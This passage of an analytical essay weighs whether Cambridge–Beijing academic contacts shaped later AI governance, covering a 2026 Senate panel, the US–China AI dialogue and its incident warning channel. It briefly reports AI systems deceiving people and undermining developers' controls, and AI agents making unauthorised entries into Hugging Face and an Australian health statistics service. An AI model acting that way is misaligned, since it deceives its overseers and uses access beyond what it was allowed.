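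In 2024 the advisory body recommended an international scientific panel on AI and a regular policy dialogue, and the UN later created both. People from the early contacts therefore helped design both institutions. The contacts are less likely to have got them their seats. Gill had already worked for the UN, and Zeng and Ruttkamp-Bloem had advised UNESCO, so Guterres's staff could easily have known all three through that work. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Zeng may also have invited Gill and Ruttkamp-Bloem in 2021 because they were already prominent at the UN.

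ÓhÉigeartaigh's later influence seems to have come more from writing than from organising meetings. He kept arguing for contact between experts, and later criticised the narrative of a US–China race. Gabbott, who admired the 2020 paper, wrote about two and a half years after it appeared that it had received surprisingly little attention outside academic circles. A paper that few officials had noticed is unlikely to have done much to bring about the talks that began a few months after Gabbott wrote.

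### The Washington panel of April 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders convened and chaired a public meeting on Capitol Hill called "Existential Risks of Artificial Intelligence and International Cooperation". The four speakers were Zeng, Xue, Tegmark and David Krueger of the University of Montreal. *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026), a report from Tsinghua University's institute for AI governance (I-AIIG), gives the date as 30 April. MIRI cites a video dated 29 April, so the institute may have used Beijing time.

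The speakers discussed the subject of the 2019 clause more directly than almost any ChinUK event did. According to MIRI, Zeng told the audience that there was no scientific evidence of a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

Zeng and Tegmark also had the longest documented connection of any Chinese and Western participants in these later events. Tegmark's Future of Life Institute brought Zeng to Puerto Rico in January 2019. Zeng signed the institute's open letter on pausing AI experiments in 2023, and both men signed the Ditchley Park statement that October. Zeng would therefore have been a natural choice of Chinese scientist to appear beside Tegmark in 2026.

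Xue was probably invited by another route. He chaired the national AI governance committee on which Zeng sat, and he had long been one of China's best-known scholars of technology policy. Sanders could also have found speakers without help, since Zeng had addressed the UN Security Council and *TIME* had named him among the most influential people in AI. Sanders hasn't explained how he chose the speakers, and it isn't known who paid for the Chinese guests' travel.

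Xue's answers are an interesting test of the 2020 paper's ideas. When Sanders asked whether the world had come together to deal with the threat from AI, Xue called the efforts so far fragmented and gave three reasons:

1. The risks are uncertain, so people may not see them coming.
2. AI changes much faster than governments can regulate it.
3. Geopolitics makes it hard for the major AI countries to design effective safeguards together.

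This list doesn't include cultural misunderstanding, but Xue then said, much as ÓhÉigeartaigh had, that the story of a race between China and the United States was inaccurate and should change. He thought the real race was among companies everywhere, and that new inventions could put another country's firms ahead. He suggested that China and the United States work together on safety standards, safety technology and emergency procedures, because no country is safe if another isn't. He also wanted them to help poorer countries gain access to AI.

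Sanders was not in the administration or the Senate majority, so he could give the scholars an audience but could not change American policy. Five months later the two governments agreed on something close to Xue's emergency procedures, though there is no sign that the panel prompted the agreement.

### The government dialogue of 2026

American and Chinese diplomats held official talks on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that AI shouldn't control nuclear weapons.

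Under President Trump, the two governments discussed AI again as part of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report of 21 September, described candid and constructive exchanges on AI during economic and trade consultations. Vice-premier He Lifeng and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, chaired the talks, according to United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Later that month Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to a continuing dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

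The governments use different names for the dialogue. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) gives both:

| Government | Name |
| --- | --- |
| China | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| United States | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |

The White House said the two leaders had chosen the term "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". Chinese officials have not followed this usage. A few days after the summit, a foreign ministry spokesman referred to an "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

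The American name, "Super Intelligence Dialogue", includes a term that the Beijing clause had put into a Chinese text seven years earlier, but with a different meaning. Trump's officials use "super intelligence" for AI in general, including systems that already exist. In the clause, as in Bostrom's work, it means something far more capable than people. The name is therefore weak evidence that the clause had influence, and the two governments could hold the dialogue without discussing the danger from such systems.

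The actual agenda comes closer to it. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He probably meant this more narrowly than the similar-sounding 2020 paper. If an AI agent from one country broke into a power grid or hospital in the other, officials would need to know quickly whether it was an accident or an attack.

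The United States and China have agreed on few details of the warning channel. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, who thought that each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents. The two would then need to agree on which incidents were serious enough to mention. Otherwise officials might send too many trivial warnings, or withhold an important one for fear of revealing a secret.

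*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the state-media commentary account 玉渊谭天, suggested similar topics for the November talks. It proposed that the two governments define a major risk and a serious loss of control, then decide what each must report and how soon. Its author had talked to people at the centre of unofficial US–China dialogues, a former OpenAI engineer and organisations that act as intermediaries between the two countries, so participants in such dialogues had a chance to explain their ideas to a Chinese state-media writer. The article doesn't connect any of them with Cambridge, and it isn't evidence that the negotiators took their advice.

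### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen. Xi told Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to a Xinhua report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But neither government included the agreement in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

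Trump also announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he gave no details of their content or timing. The announcement was still a change from September, when he had been reluctant to add safeguards.

The Shenzhen meeting probably wasn't the promised exchange between the two teams. Five days later, a photo caption beside a commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin (Abiri 2026, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*) still described the next round as due in November. United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed it for the 27th. No other outlet seems to have given that date, and it is unclear whether the teams met.

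Accounts differ on which talks were the first round. United Daily News counted the September exchange as the first, but according to Yeni Şafak, the American administration gave that description to the November talks. Neither count includes the 2024 meeting in Geneva.

### Other explanations

The results of the test are uneven:

| Event | Convenor | People or bodies from the early contacts | Earlier ideas in the statements | Without the early contacts? | Link to those contacts |
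| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | British government | Chinese Academy of Sciences, Future of Life Institute, Tse's Concordia AI | Only general ones | Almost certain to happen | Documented for people, plausible for the choice of guests |
| IDAIS, from 2023 | Four senior scientists | Zeng, Huang, Tegmark, Ord, Berggruen Institute | Cold War precedent; the red lines were new | Likely to happen | Documented for people, plausible for influence |
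| UN advisory body, 2023 | UN secretary-general | Zeng, Tallinn, Gill, Ruttkamp-Bloem | Cooperation in general | Almost certain to happen | Documented for people, plausible for influence |
| Washington panel, 2026 | Senator Sanders | Zeng, Tegmark | Danger of superintelligence; doubts about the race story | Likely to happen, perhaps with other speakers | Documented for people, plausible for the choice of speakers |
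| US–China dialogue, 2026 | The two governments | None visible | None distinctive | Almost certain to happen | Absent |

The timing suggests that ChatGPT was the main cause of the events in 2023. The Cambridge–Beijing contacts produced no government meeting on advanced AI in the more than four years between the release of the Beijing AI Principles and the Bletchley summit. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, Britain had held the summit, the UN had appointed its advisory body and the first IDAIS meeting had taken place. By then ChinUK had apparently stopped running workshops.

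Rapid progress in AI also gave scientists better evidence. In 2019 Zeng could only speculate about how a very capable system might behave, but in Shanghai in 2025, Hinton, Yao and their colleagues could point to existing systems that had deceived people or undermined their developers' controls. Test results from products already on sale were harder for officials to ignore than philosophical arguments about superintelligence.

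The incidents of 2026 best explain the warning channel. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI also disclosed that in June one of its models had entered private parts of an Australian government service for health statistics. Triolo said this kind of unauthorised access would be a likely reason for one government to notify the other. The researcher Christopher LaRoche made the same connection in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, warning that neither Washington nor Beijing had a clear way to reassure the other after such an incident.

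American confidence may also have helped. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, thought Trump's belief that the United States was ahead gave him more room to approve the talks, according to The Straits Times. That explanation has little to do with trust between cultures.

Other unofficial dialogues are also more likely than Cambridge's to have influenced the governments. Brookings and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy began one on AI and national security in October 2019, a month before ChinUK launched. John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led it. In 2023 the Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, brought American AI companies and Chinese experts together in Geneva.

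The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue dealt with military AI, as did Biden and Xi's agreement about nuclear weapons and the agreement Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen. The dialogue's leaders also had more government experience than the philosophers in Cambridge. Both facts make it more plausible that the dialogue influenced these agreements, though presidents have their own military advisers and could have decided without any unofficial dialogue that a machine shouldn't start a nuclear war.
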